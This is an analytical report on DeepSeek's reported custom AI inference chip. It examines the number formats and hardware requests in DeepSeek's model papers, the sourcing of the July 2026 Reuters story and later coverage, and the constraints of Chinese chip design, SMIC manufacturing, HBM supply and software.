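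The format comes from the Open Compute Project's *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (2023), an industry standard that AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm helped to write. *Microscaling Data Formats* (2023) explains that all the standard's number formats use this kind of scale, usually with one scale for every 32 numbers. DeepSeek picked an existing standard that Nvidia's newest chips already supported and Chinese chips could support fairly easily. Huxiu is therefore wrong to credit DeepSeek with defining a format that chip makers then adapted to.

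Using the same standard doesn't guarantee the same results. The 2023 specification recommends rounding the scale down, while Nvidia's training method rounds it up. In the example above, rounding down would give a scale of 2, and the 1,000 would become 500, still too large for FP8. The chip would cap it at 448, which becomes 896 when scaled back up. Wallstreetcn reports that rounding down makes very large training runs more likely to go wrong.

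### What Chinese chip makers gained from it

Jiang reports in *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency* that DeepSeek didn't name a chip maker or say whether the coming chips were for training or inference. Investors guessed at the chip maker, and shares in Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, rose 20% the next day. People soon made large claims about the UE8M0 FP8 format.

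For a group of 32 FP8 numbers, UE8M0 reduces the data to be moved by about 8%. The numbers take up 256 bits, and their shared scaling factor adds 32 bits in an ordinary format or 8 bits in UE8M0, so the total falls from 288 to 264 bits. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* gives the reduction in memory bandwidth overhead as 75%, which is true only of the scaling factors. The total saving would be smaller with the larger groups that DeepSeek used in V3.

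Huxiu's article says that 15 Chinese chip makers, including Moore Threads and VeriSilicon, tested and adopted the format within weeks, and that efficiency rose by more than 300% in some tests. It doesn't name the other 13 or give a source for either number. The 300% figure appeared as early as the day after V3.1 came out, in *DeepSeek-V3.1 来袭* (2025) on the Chinese electronics site EEFocus, which attributes it only to "some tests".

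The figure is also hard to explain, because a 300% increase means four times the speed. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the data, which should at most double the speed of a chip limited by how fast it can read memory, and the new scale saves a few percent more. If a chip did become four times as fast, most of the gain probably came from other improvements to its software.

The evidence is better for a few individual companies. Wallstreetcn reported that Moore Threads claimed good support for UE8M0, and that a VeriSilicon design had improved FP8 support. Geopolitechs lists two Cambricon chips as able to use FP8. Moore Threads' product page for the MTT S5000, its main data-center chip, advertises formats from FP8 to FP64. But DeepSeek had asked for chips that can apply power-of-two scales inside their matrix units, and a chip can support FP8 without being able to do that.

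Moore Threads has also published speeds for the S5000. Running the full DeepSeek R1 model, one card processed more than 4,000 tokens per second in prefill and 1,000 in decode, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. These speeds are for the whole system after a lot of tuning, so they don't show how much the number format contributed.

The claim of 15 adopters may mix support for UE8M0 with compatibility with DeepSeek's models. *Chinese Chipmakers Race to Adapt Chips to DeepSeek Chatbot* (Zheng, 2025) reported that Huawei's Ascend unit, MetaX, Biren and Loongson had all declared their chips compatible with the models by February 2025, half a year before V3.1. Public evidence indicates that a handful of companies have FP8 hardware and that at least one has claimed to handle UE8M0 well.

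### DeepGEMM and TileLang

DeepSeek's published code gives chip designers more detail than its papers do. For V4, DeepSeek used DeepGEMM, its open library for matrix multiplication, instead of Nvidia's library, partly so that a token gets exactly the same result whatever other tokens are in the batch. DeepGEMM also supports UE8M0.

BestHub's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips* points out that DeepGEMM targets Nvidia GPUs and CUDA. Huxiu's claim that chip designers could run the library as soon as they had it is therefore wrong for Chinese chips. A designer can read the code to learn which matrix sizes and formats DeepSeek's models use, but has to write new code for another chip.

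TileLang, a programming language for describing calculations on blocks of data, could reduce that work. Its compiler turns these descriptions into code for a particular chip. V4's design would have needed hundreds of small separate operations, but the engineers used TileLang to write combined programs that replaced most of them. TileLang also let them quickly try new versions of the attention calculation.

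If DeepSeek's own chip had a TileLang compiler, the company could probably reuse much of this code instead of translating it from CUDA by hand. DeepSeek hasn't said that it chose TileLang for this reason, and writing a good compiler would be a large job.

### V4's compressed attention

V4 changed what a chip has to do when it processes a long text. The model alternates between two kinds of layer, both of which first merge groups of earlier tokens into single entries in the KV cache, rather than comparing each new token with every earlier one.

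In compressed sparse attention, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens has 250,000 entries. A small component called the indexer uses fast FP4 arithmetic to score each entry by how relevant it seems to the new token. The layer then reads only the highest-scoring entries, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.

Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800 entries for the same text, few enough for the layer to read them all. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

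DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, even though V4-Pro uses more weights per token. For V4-Flash the figures are 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller on short texts, where the cache takes up little memory.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which studied other models, estimates that with a million tokens and many users at once, models with ordinary attention spend over 94% of each decode step reading the KV cache. With a cache one tenth the size, the same memory can hold ten times as many long conversations, so a chip for V4 could have less memory than a chip for older models, or serve more people.

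The indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries for every new token, so some of the computation keeps growing with the length of the text. The selected entries may also be scattered across memory, which chips read less efficiently than data stored in one continuous block. DeepSeek doubled the speed of the selection step by storing the scores in 16 bits instead of 32, and the step still picked 99.7% of the same entries. A custom chip could have circuits for scoring and selecting, which would suit V4 very well. DeepSeek didn't ask vendors for such circuits, perhaps because the next model may work differently.

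### FP4 weights

V4 stores the weights of its routed experts in FP4, with one shared UE8M0 scale for every 32 weights, so each weight takes up 4.25 bits on average. DeepSeek trained the model to tolerate the lower precision by rounding the weights to FP4 during the later stages of training and converting them back to FP8 for the calculations. During inference, the model uses the FP4 weights directly.

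The routed experts hold about 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights. They take up around 820 GB in FP4. If the other weights use one byte each, the whole model needs roughly 870 GB instead of 1,600 GB.

The saving per token is smaller because the chip reads only six routed experts per layer but always reads the other parts of the model. About 24 billion of the 49 billion weights used for each token are in FP4. On the same assumption about the remaining weights, the chip has to read around 38 GB per token, almost the same as for V3, which has far fewer weights. A chip with 4 TB per second of memory bandwidth could still generate at most a little over 100 tokens per second for a single user.

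The engineers write that existing chips multiply an FP4 weight by an FP8 activation no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, but that future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently. A company designing a chip for V4 would have an obvious reason to include that improvement.

### How much bandwidth is enough

The first of the V4 paper's four proposals is a rule for balancing a chip's computing speed against its link speed. V4 transfers data while its experts are computing, so the transfer adds no time unless it takes longer than the computation.

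Each expert in V4-Pro consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 weights. A token passing through uses every weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the expert performs 6 × 7,168 × 3,072 operations, or about 132 million. The system has to send the expert 7,168 numbers at one byte each and return 7,168 results at two bytes each, which makes 21,504 bytes. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives 6,144. (The 7,168 cancels out, so the answer is simply twice 3,072.)

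If C is the number of operations the chip can perform per second and B is the number of bytes its links can carry per second, the transfer stays hidden when

C / B ≤ 6,144 operations per byte.

A chip that performs 1 PFLOP/s, a thousand trillion operations per second, therefore needs links of about 163 GB per second. The engineers advise vendors to aim for this ratio, since faster links take up more space on the chip and bring little benefit.

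The new rule is consistent with the ISCA paper, in which 18 times the bandwidth made V3 18 times as fast. An H800 can perform about 2 PFLOP/s in FP8, so by the new rule it would need around 325 GB per second to run V4-Pro. The 50 GB per second in the paper's first example was far too little, and the 900 GB per second in the second was more than enough.

The rule depends on the size of the experts, and V4-Flash's smaller ones need 244 GB per second for each PFLOP/s. It also assumes the chip runs at peak speed, but in decode a chip that is waiting for memory runs more slowly, so slower links may be enough. And it counts only the amount of data, so a network with long delays could still slow the chip down.

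The rule is fairly encouraging for a Chinese chip designer who has to accept a slower processor, because the links can be slower too. A processor with half the arithmetic throughput of a leading GPU needs links only half as fast.

The other three proposals are shorter:

- DeepSeek's software now keeps the arithmetic units, memory and network busy at the same time, and chips slow themselves down when they reach their power limit. The engineers want enough spare power for all three to run at full load.
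- In V4, each chip fetches the data it needs from other chips, because telling another chip that data has arrived takes too long. Faster signals between chips would let the sender push the data instead, which would be a more natural way to program the system.
- Between its matrix multiplications, each expert applies a function called SwiGLU, which involves exponentials and division and can hold up the matrix units. The engineers propose replacing it with a simpler function.

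The last proposal would change the model more than the chip. DeepSeek can make this change without a vendor's help, and its future chips could then have less circuitry for exponentials.

### Which requests matter for inference

DeepSeek's engineers wrote about training and inference together and didn't rank their requests. The table groups the main requests by the stage of work that needs them.

| Request | Year | Value for training | Value for inference |
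|---|---|---|---|
| More precise totals for FP8 | 2025 | High, since small errors build up | Lower |
| Scaling factors inside the matrix units | 2025 | High | High |
| Circuits to compress data between chips | 2025 | High | High, since they shorten every exchange |
| Separate communication processor | 2025 | High, frees up to 20 of 132 blocks | Moderate |
| Fast links that work as one network | 2025 | High | High, since links limit decode speed |
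| Traffic priorities and a faster CPU connection | 2025 | Moderate | High, for moving the KV cache |
| Detection of silent calculation errors | 2025 | High, since one error can spoil a long run | Lower |
| Memory stacked on the processor | 2025 | Moderate | High |
| Faster FP4 by FP8 arithmetic | 2026 | Low, since V4 trains in FP8 | High, mostly in prefill |
| Links matched to calculating speed | 2026 | High | High |
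| Spare power for full load | 2026 | High | High |
| Faster signals between chips | 2026 | Moderate | High |
| Simpler function inside experts | 2026 | Moderate | Moderate |

An inference chip could omit some features DeepSeek requested in 2025, including the highest-precision accumulation and the more elaborate error checks. Those features would matter if DeepSeek also wanted to train models on the chip.

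### The chip these papers imply

A chip that followed the inference requests would store expert weights in FP4 and multiply them directly by FP8 activations. Its matrix units would apply the power-of-two scales themselves. It would have at least 163 GB per second of link bandwidth for each PFLOP/s, network circuits in the same package and short delays between chips. It would also have the fastest memory its makers could get, and enough power to run its matrix units, memory and links at full load simultaneously. Apart from the FP4 arithmetic, little of this is specific to DeepSeek, and a good inference chip for any large mixture-of-experts model would look similar.

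The papers don't settle how much computing power the chip should have relative to its memory bandwidth, because that depends on how many people use it at once. A hypothetical chip with 1 PFLOP/s and 4 TB per second of memory bandwidth has to perform 250 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Processing one token takes about 3.8 operations per byte of FP4 weights, so each expert needs around 66 tokens at a time. V4-Pro sends each token to six of 384 experts, so the system has to process some 4,250 tokens together. With fewer, much of the computing power would go unused, and DeepSeek would do better to spend the money on memory.

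The papers also don't specify whether a chip should use HBM, something cheaper or a mixture. Stacking memory on the processor was a suggestion for the long term. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek would want one chip for all inference or separate ones for prefill and decode, which it already runs on different groups of GPUs. The papers give no size, price or manufacturing process, and a design that assumed Taiwanese manufacturing might not fit on a chip that a Chinese foundry could make.

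## The Reuters report of 7 July 2026

Reuters published even less technical detail about the chip than DeepSeek's papers contain about the hardware its engineers want. The story credits "Reuters staff" instead of named reporters. Its account of the project comes from three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the information isn't public. Reuters did not say whether they work for DeepSeek, an investor or one of the companies DeepSeek had approached.

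The three people didn't all vouch for every claim.

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek is developing its own AI chip | All three people |
| The chip is for inference, not for training new models | "The sources", apparently all three |
| The work is at an early stage | All three |
| DeepSeek has contacted outside partners and held talks with chip-design, foundry and memory companies | All three |
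| DeepSeek has hired more chip-design engineers in recent months, privately and without public job advertisements | Two |
| The effort began about a year earlier, so around the middle of 2025 | One |
| The chip could reduce DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia and Huawei | Nobody; this is Reuters' own comment |

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

"Developing" can mean anything from planning a chip to nearly finishing its design. Here it probably means something close to planning, because a company still talking to chip-design firms may not have decided who will design the chip. Talks with foundries and memory makers are a normal early step, since engineers can't lay out a chip until they know the foundry's manufacturing rules and what kind of memory the chip will use. Reuters does not report any of the three people saying that circuits exist.

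### What Reuters left out

Reuters named no foundry, design partner or memory supplier. It gave no manufacturing process, type of memory, budget or date for the first working samples. It also didn't say whether DeepSeek would sell the chip to other companies or use it only to run its own service.

Reuters has given such details about other Chinese chips. In February 2026, *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was negotiating for Samsung to make its inference chip. ByteDance expected samples by the end of March and planned to produce at least 100,000 chips in 2026, perhaps rising to 350,000. That story had about as many sources as the one on DeepSeek.

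The simplest explanation for the difference is that DeepSeek's project was much less advanced. A company that hasn't chosen a foundry has no sample date to leak. The sources may also have known only part of the plan. An employee of a memory maker, for example, could know that DeepSeek had been in touch but not know its budget.

### Details that other outlets added

Within days, other outlets filled some of these gaps with details that aren't in the Reuters text. The most important is the name of the foundry. The Next Web's *DeepSeek is reportedly designing its own AI chip to sidestep US curbs* cites Reuters as saying that SMIC, China's largest foundry, would make the chip, but Reuters named no foundry. (The Next Web also dates the story to Monday, but 7 July was a Tuesday.) SMIC is a reasonable guess, because US rules keep Chinese designers out of the most advanced foreign foundries. But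 ByteDance's talks with Samsung show that a Chinese company can at least try to have an AI chip made abroad.

SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek follows OpenAI in developing its own custom inference chips* (2026) says Reuters' sources reported that DeepSeek doesn't want to depend too much on Huawei. That may well be true, but Reuters wrote only that the chip could reduce this dependence, and didn't attribute that to its sources. Wu's *DeepSeek begins in-house AI chip development to cut reliance on NVIDIA* (2026) describes a team covering chip architecture, verification and software, but Reuters described no team, and Wu cites no other source for it.

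Later coverage also misreported DeepSeek's response. DeepSeek had not replied to Reuters, but CTech's *DeepSeek moves beyond AI models with custom chip project* and Chen Junda (2026), in *DeepSeek造芯进展曝出* on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, both say the company declined to comment. Zhidongxi's headline suggests that Liang may have been planning for chips three years earlier. As evidence, the article cites interviews from 2023 and 2024 in which Liang talked about export bans and about deploying as much computing power as possible, but neither remark is about designing a chip.

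### Whether anyone else confirmed the chip

No other outlet appears to have confirmed the chip from its own sources. The South China Morning Post came closest. Two days after the Reuters report, Wency Chen's *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the situation who said DeepSeek was hiring chip-design staff without posting the jobs. The newspaper relied on Reuters for the project's start date and early stage. Neither outlet identified its sources, so the two people may have been among Reuters' three.

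Analysts' notes don't independently confirm the report either, because they take their facts about the chip from Reuters. Harold, in *DeepSeek moves toward its own AI chip*, takes the project as a sign that Chinese AI companies are bringing more of their supply chain in-house. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, discusses the obstacles to the project. All of this coverage relies on a single investigation.

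The report deserves some trust because Reuters' earlier reports on DeepSeek from unnamed sources have held up fairly well. Huawei's quick support for V4 in April fitted Reuters' earlier story about a head start, and DeepSeek's funding round came close to the $7 billion that Reuters had reported in advance. Different people may have supplied those stories, so their accuracy is better evidence of Reuters' checking than of the reliability of the three sources for this report.

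The report is also more credible because its claims are modest. The three people described an early project that was still looking for partners. Someone who wanted to impress investors or frighten Huawei would have had reason to describe a finished design or a signed contract.

Hu Zhe, in Huxiu's *大模型公司造芯* (2026), argues that the news had already strengthened DeepSeek's position in recruitment and in negotiations with suppliers. If DeepSeek is buying large numbers of Ascend chips, it would benefit from Huawei thinking it might one day need fewer. These benefits give someone close to the company a motive to leak the plan. That motive doesn't mean the project is fictitious, since the threat is more convincing if DeepSeek is actually contacting suppliers, but it is a reason to be careful about judging how committed the company is.

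Hu also thinks that DeepSeek's silence makes the story more likely to be true. Hu contrasts DeepSeek with Zhipu, a rival reported on the same day to be considering a chip, whose shares rose by as much as 9.9%. But DeepSeek is silent about most things, and would probably have been silent whether the story was right or wrong. In February it didn't answer Reuters about the much more damaging allegation that it had trained a model on banned Blackwell chips. The Chinese business site TMTPost (2026) noted on 11 July that DeepSeek still hadn't responded to the chip story, and the company had neither confirmed nor denied it when Hu wrote on 15 July.

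### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

The private hiring is the best-supported part of the story, since Reuters and the South China Morning Post each cited two sources for it. The Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes had already reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had begun "a major recruitment drive for semiconductor design talent", as quoted in TechPowerUp's *DeepSeek Reportedly Pursuing Development of Proprietary AI Chip* (2025). DigiTimes took this as a sign that the company might plan its own processor but, according to TechPowerUp, gave no details of a design.

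The recruitment drive reported by DigiTimes came about five months before the start date given by Reuters' single source. DeepSeek may have hired a few people first and started the project after they had studied whether it was feasible, or "about a year" may have been a loose estimate. The 2025 hiring may also have had nothing to do with the later project, since model developers can use chip engineers for other work, such as testing suppliers' hardware or writing the kind of requests that DeepSeek published in June 2025.

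DeepSeek had good reasons to start the project in mid-2025, if it did begin then. Its engineers had just presented their list of hardware problems, and the attempt to train R2 on Ascend had recently failed. These events make the date plausible, but they would also make it easy to guess.

On 25 June 2026, twelve days before Reuters published its report, DeepSeek publicly advertised 33 kinds of job. None was in chip design, which seems at first to contradict the report. The jobs included work on compilers, communication between chips, distributed storage, data-center planning and the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations. Huxiu, apparently the only source for the count of 33, describes the recruitment round as the company's largest ever.

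DeepSeek's public job list can't show how far the chip project had got. Huxiu infers from it that DeepSeek had barely started on the hardest parts, which are designing the chip's architecture, checking the design in simulation and getting it made. But the list would look the same whether DeepSeek was hiring chip designers privately, as four anonymous people said (or fewer, if some spoke to both outlets), or had no chip project at all. What Reuters' sources said about the project's progress is better evidence that it was at an early stage.

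The other jobs don't reveal much either. A company with its own chip would need compiler engineers, but so would a company moving its models from Nvidia to Huawei chips, which DeepSeek was certainly doing. The data-center jobs fit an expansion that was already under way. Ye (2026) reports in *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注* that DeepSeek had been advertising since April for people to build and run data centers in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

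### The claim that investors' money was set aside for a chip

Huxiu also writes that 60% to 70% of the 51 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in June would go to computing infrastructure, and that the plan listed an in-house AI chip. If true, this would be the strongest support for Reuters' story, because it would mean that DeepSeek had told investors about the project. The infrastructure budget would be about 31 to 36 billion yuan, from which the company could pay for the chip.

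Huxiu gives no source for the percentages or for the chip, and no earlier account of the funding round seems to contain either. Ye's article, written a few days after the round became public, discusses the need for more capital spending and a report that DeepSeek had started building its own data centers, which Ye couldn't confirm with the company. Reuters mentioned the round in its chip story, but said only that the two coincided. Wu's article of 8 July comes closest to Huxiu's claim. Wu expects chip development to become a priority for the new money, but doesn't attribute this to DeepSeek or an investor. Huxiu published five days later and may have repeated that kind of speculation as fact. Its claim should count as untraced until someone produces a document or a named source.

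According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek needs more cash just weeks after closing its first $7 billion*, DeepSeek wanted more money to build data centers and buy AI chips. These plans don't show whether Reuters' story is right, because DeepSeek would have to buy chips whether it had no chip project or its own chip was still years away.

### Nvidia's shares on the day

Nvidia's shares fell about 1.6% before the US market opened on 7 July, Reuters reported. A price move after news can show how investors expect the news to affect a company's future profits, but only if the news was the main cause of the move.

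A fall of 1.6% is too small to establish that. A share with an annual volatility of 35% typically moves about 2.2% in a day (35 divided by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year). Nvidia's volatility has usually been higher, so its shares often move by more than 1.6% when nothing in particular has happened. Fewer people trade before the market opens, so small orders can move the price further.

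Nvidia's share price may also have fallen for another reason. Headlines on Fortune's website around 8 July reported a global fall in share prices after Iran struck 85 US military sites in the Gulf. It isn't clear whether that fall had begun when Reuters noted Nvidia's price. A fair test would check whether Nvidia fell further than other chip makers over the same minutes. Even a clear result would show only what traders believed about the report, and they had no more information than other readers about whether DeepSeek was building a chip or whether it would work.

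### Whether Huawei or Nvidia had more to lose

Richard Windsor, an analyst at Radio Free Mobile, told Reuters that the news didn't affect Nvidia, because "Nvidia is at zero in China and staying there". Windsor also saw almost no chance of DeepSeek selling chips outside China unless it got access to leading-edge manufacturing. If both points are right, the DeepSeek chip could take few, if any, sales from Nvidia.

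Semafor's *DeepSeek’s AI chip plans* (2026) said instead that the project could increase the pressure on Nvidia and challenge Huawei's lead in China. This is partly right, because Nvidia still hoped to return to the Chinese market, and each Chinese company that develops an alternative makes a return less valuable. But Nvidia would be losing possible future sales, which have since become less likely. Semafor's *DeepSeek takes control of its hardware* (2026) noted the next day that Nvidia had struggled to restart sales in China even after President Trump began allowing some exports in 2025. In November, Nvidia assumed no data-center computing revenue from China in its outlook for the next quarter, according to Chen Qingrui's *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026).

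Huawei had sales at risk. Reuters put its share of China's AI chip market at around half and said the DeepSeek chip might add to its difficulties. The Taiwanese site TechNews (2026) predicted in its headline that the chip would hurt Huawei more than Nvidia. Huawei isn't listed on any stock exchange, so there was no share price reaction to compare with the one Reuters reported for Nvidia.

The damage to Huawei would probably come slowly. Ascend chips were scarce in 2026, so other customers would have taken any that DeepSeek didn't buy. Huawei would lose more if DeepSeek stopped adapting its models for Ascend before other chips. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis had called the relationship symbiotic in October, because Huawei had needed a leading AI developer to prove its chips and DeepSeek had needed computing power. An inference chip of its own would give DeepSeek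 less reason to put Ascend first, but only once it could make the chip in large numbers. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) stressed that after designing a chip, companies have to compete for manufacturing that is already scarce.

Other analysts focused on why DeepSeek might want its own chip. Arisa Liu of Taiwan Industry Economics Services told the South China Morning Post that companies design their own chips mainly to fit hardware and software together and reduce long-term operating costs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, wrote that China's leading developers increasingly treat chips as an extension of their models. Both explanations are sensible, but neither analyst claimed to know what DeepSeek had decided.

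### Reports from August to December 2026

In the five months after the Reuters story, no outlet appears to have named a design partner or foundry for the chip, reported a tape-out or published a denial by DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence that the company has given up. OpenAI took nine months to go from first design to tape-out, and even at that pace, a project still looking for partners in July could hardly have taped out by December.

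No partner has been named, which is slightly more informative because ByteDance's talks with Samsung leaked while they were under way. DeepSeek may be better at keeping secrets, or it may not have signed with anyone. There is no public sign that the project has moved beyond the stage Reuters described.

DeepSeek's most recent chip announcement concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it open-sourced DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on them, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Even if work on its own chip is going well, DeepSeek needs Ascend to work until that chip is ready.

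## Designing and manufacturing an inference chip in China

Engineers build an AI chip in a fairly fixed order. They specify what it must do, choose an architecture, design the circuits, check the design and send it to a foundry. A packaging company then joins the finished silicon to memory, and programmers write the software that lets models run on the chip. As Huxiu points out, DeepSeek has experience only with the first and last steps. It knows what its models need from a chip, and it can make them run on chips that other companies designed.

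### From specification to tape-out

The specification sets targets for speed, memory, power and cost. DeepSeek's published requests to chip makers already cover much of this, but they don't specify the ratio of arithmetic capacity to memory. A team that knows its models well can usually settle such questions in a few months.

Chip architects then divide the processor into cores, decide how much memory to put on the chip itself, and plan the paths connecting the cores and memory. They test these choices in a software simulator, which is much cheaper to change than a circuit. OpenAI's simulator for its Jalapeño chip predicts the real chip's speed to within 5%, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek's engineers have spent years measuring where GPUs lose time, which would help them build such a simulator. But they have never published a processor design, so the company would have to hire experienced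 architects.

Circuit designers write the architecture in a hardware description language, and layout engineers turn it into transistors and wires that fit one foundry's process. First-time developers usually buy ready-made designs for standard parts, such as memory controllers and high-speed links, and pay a specialist for the layout. OpenAI designed the core of its Jalapeño chip itself and relied on Broadcom for specific knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). DeepSeek could hire a Chinese design-services company such as VeriSilicon for this work.

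Huxiu writes that checking a chip's design often takes more labor than designing it. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) describes the main methods. Engineers first run a virtual version of the chip in simulation. Later they load the design into an FPGA, a chip that can imitate other processors, to get more detailed measurements. They also use formal verification, which covers every combination of conditions instead of a sample. DeepSeek has shown no experience in this work and would need specialists, probably many of them.

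All these steps depend on design software, most of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens. Since 2022 the US has restricted the software needed to design gate-all-around transistors, which foundries use in their newest processes. That doesn't affect a chip made by a Chinese foundry, because no Chinese foundry mass-produces such transistors. But in May 2025 the US stopped nearly all sales of chip-design software to China for several weeks, and it could do so again in the middle of a project.

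Huxiu estimates that a tape-out on an advanced process costs from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million). That is a small part of a project's total cost, so the delay from a failed tape-out does more damage than the expense. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025 and that by late August 2026 its engineers had worked with actual chips for only three months. They had apparently waited about six months for the first samples. Although the first design was successful, it needed corrections, and the corrected version was already in production at the foundry.

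### What foreign foundries may make

A chip's layout is specific to one foundry's process, so DeepSeek has to choose a foundry early. Foundries describe their processes in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number generally means more transistors fit in the same area.

Chinese designers can still place some orders with foreign foundries, although the most advanced ones are closed to them. Under a US rule of January 2025, foundries must presume that any processor made on a 16 nm process or better is a restricted AI chip. They can set this presumption aside if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and an approved company confirms the count. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027. The chip must also stay below separate performance limits.

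A small decode chip might fit within these limits, but DeepSeek would then need several to replace a large one, and more data would have to move between them. Washington could also tighten the rule after DeepSeek had spent two years on a design, and moving that design to SMIC would mean redoing the layout and much of the checking.

Washington has reason to watch such orders closely. In 2024 Huawei got around earlier restrictions and bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to the research group Epoch AI. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many chips at once.)

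### SMIC's yield and output

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030, because export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is as important as density. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters has a yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, the yield would be 35% for a die (a single piece of silicon) of 400 square millimeters and 12% for a die of 800 square millimeters.

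A standard wafer fits about 143 of the 400 mm² dies, of which around 50 would work, but only 65 of the 800 mm² dies, of which eight would work. Huawei's design choices are consistent with these yields. Its 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 mm².

Cambricon also uses SMIC, and Tom's Hardware reported that only about one in five Cambricon chips met their targets, although the company could sell some of the others as weaker products. The formula gives the same 20% yield for a die of about 620 mm² at the defect rate above. That is a plausible size for an AI chip, so the assumed defect rate seems reasonable.

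Estimates of SMIC's volume differ widely. SemiAnalysis put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. But Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and aimed to reach 100,000 within one or two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The estimates may differ because SemiAnalysis counts what installed machines could produce and Nikkei counts actual output. A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, may add several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

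DeepSeek's order would be small even by the lower estimate. If it wanted 50,000 chips, each with two 400 mm² dies, and lost a fifth in packaging (the rate Epoch AI assumes for Huawei), each wafer would yield about 20 finished chips and the order would take about 2,500 wafers. At Cambricon's yield, it would take around 4,400. Either way, the order would use a fraction of SMIC's monthly output, but SMIC would have to be willing to take wafers away from Huawei and Cambricon.

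### Packaging and the shortage of HBM

Memory is much harder to get. The US restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Chinese designers will depend on smuggled memory and on domestic producers, mainly CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

CXMT's HBM is about two generations behind the best, but its output is growing fast. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, puts CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

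Huawei takes most of this supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have enough Chinese-made HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of its Ascend 950DT chips, with 96 GB each. This assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all the output of XMC, a producer a tenth as large. The remaining HBM would be enough for only about 70,000 similar chips from all other Chinese designers. If DeepSeek ordered 50,000 such chips, it would need about 70% of that HBM and would compete for it with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba.

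The outlook is better for a chip that arrives later. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall to 65% by 2028. That would leave other companies with 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, up from about 7,500 at the end of 2026.

Packaging connects the processor dies to the HBM through an interposer, a base usually made of silicon, with thousands of very fine wires. DeepSeek would buy this service, and China has large, experienced packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. But a failed package can waste good processors and scarce memory, and each failure costs more when the designer combines more dies to make up for SMIC's weaker process.

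### Drivers and compilers

A new chip also needs a compiler, drivers that let a computer control it, and fast low-level programs for each calculation in the model. DeepSeek is strongest at this software work. Its engineers have written such low-level programs for Nvidia GPUs and adapted its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips.

OpenAI's experience with its Jalapeño chip suggests that DeepSeek could use AI to help write its own chip's software. OpenAI began with no software for Jalapeño, and its coding model Codex did much of the later work. When OpenAI decided to test DeepSeek R1 on the chip, it had no code for multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's way of compressing the KV cache. Codex wrote the code without help from OpenAI's specialists, according to SemiAnalysis. Software changes also more than doubled the chip's output at some settings in less than two weeks. DeepSeek already knows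 its own attention method thoroughly, which should help it do similar work.

Huawei's experience suggests that the software for DeepSeek's chip could take years to develop. Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind CUDA. Huawei has to support many customers and models, while DeepSeek could start with one family of models. If DeepSeek wanted to sell the chip, it would have to support many more.

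### What an inference chip can do without

An inference chip can ease some of these limits, but each saving has a price in speed or in the number of chips.

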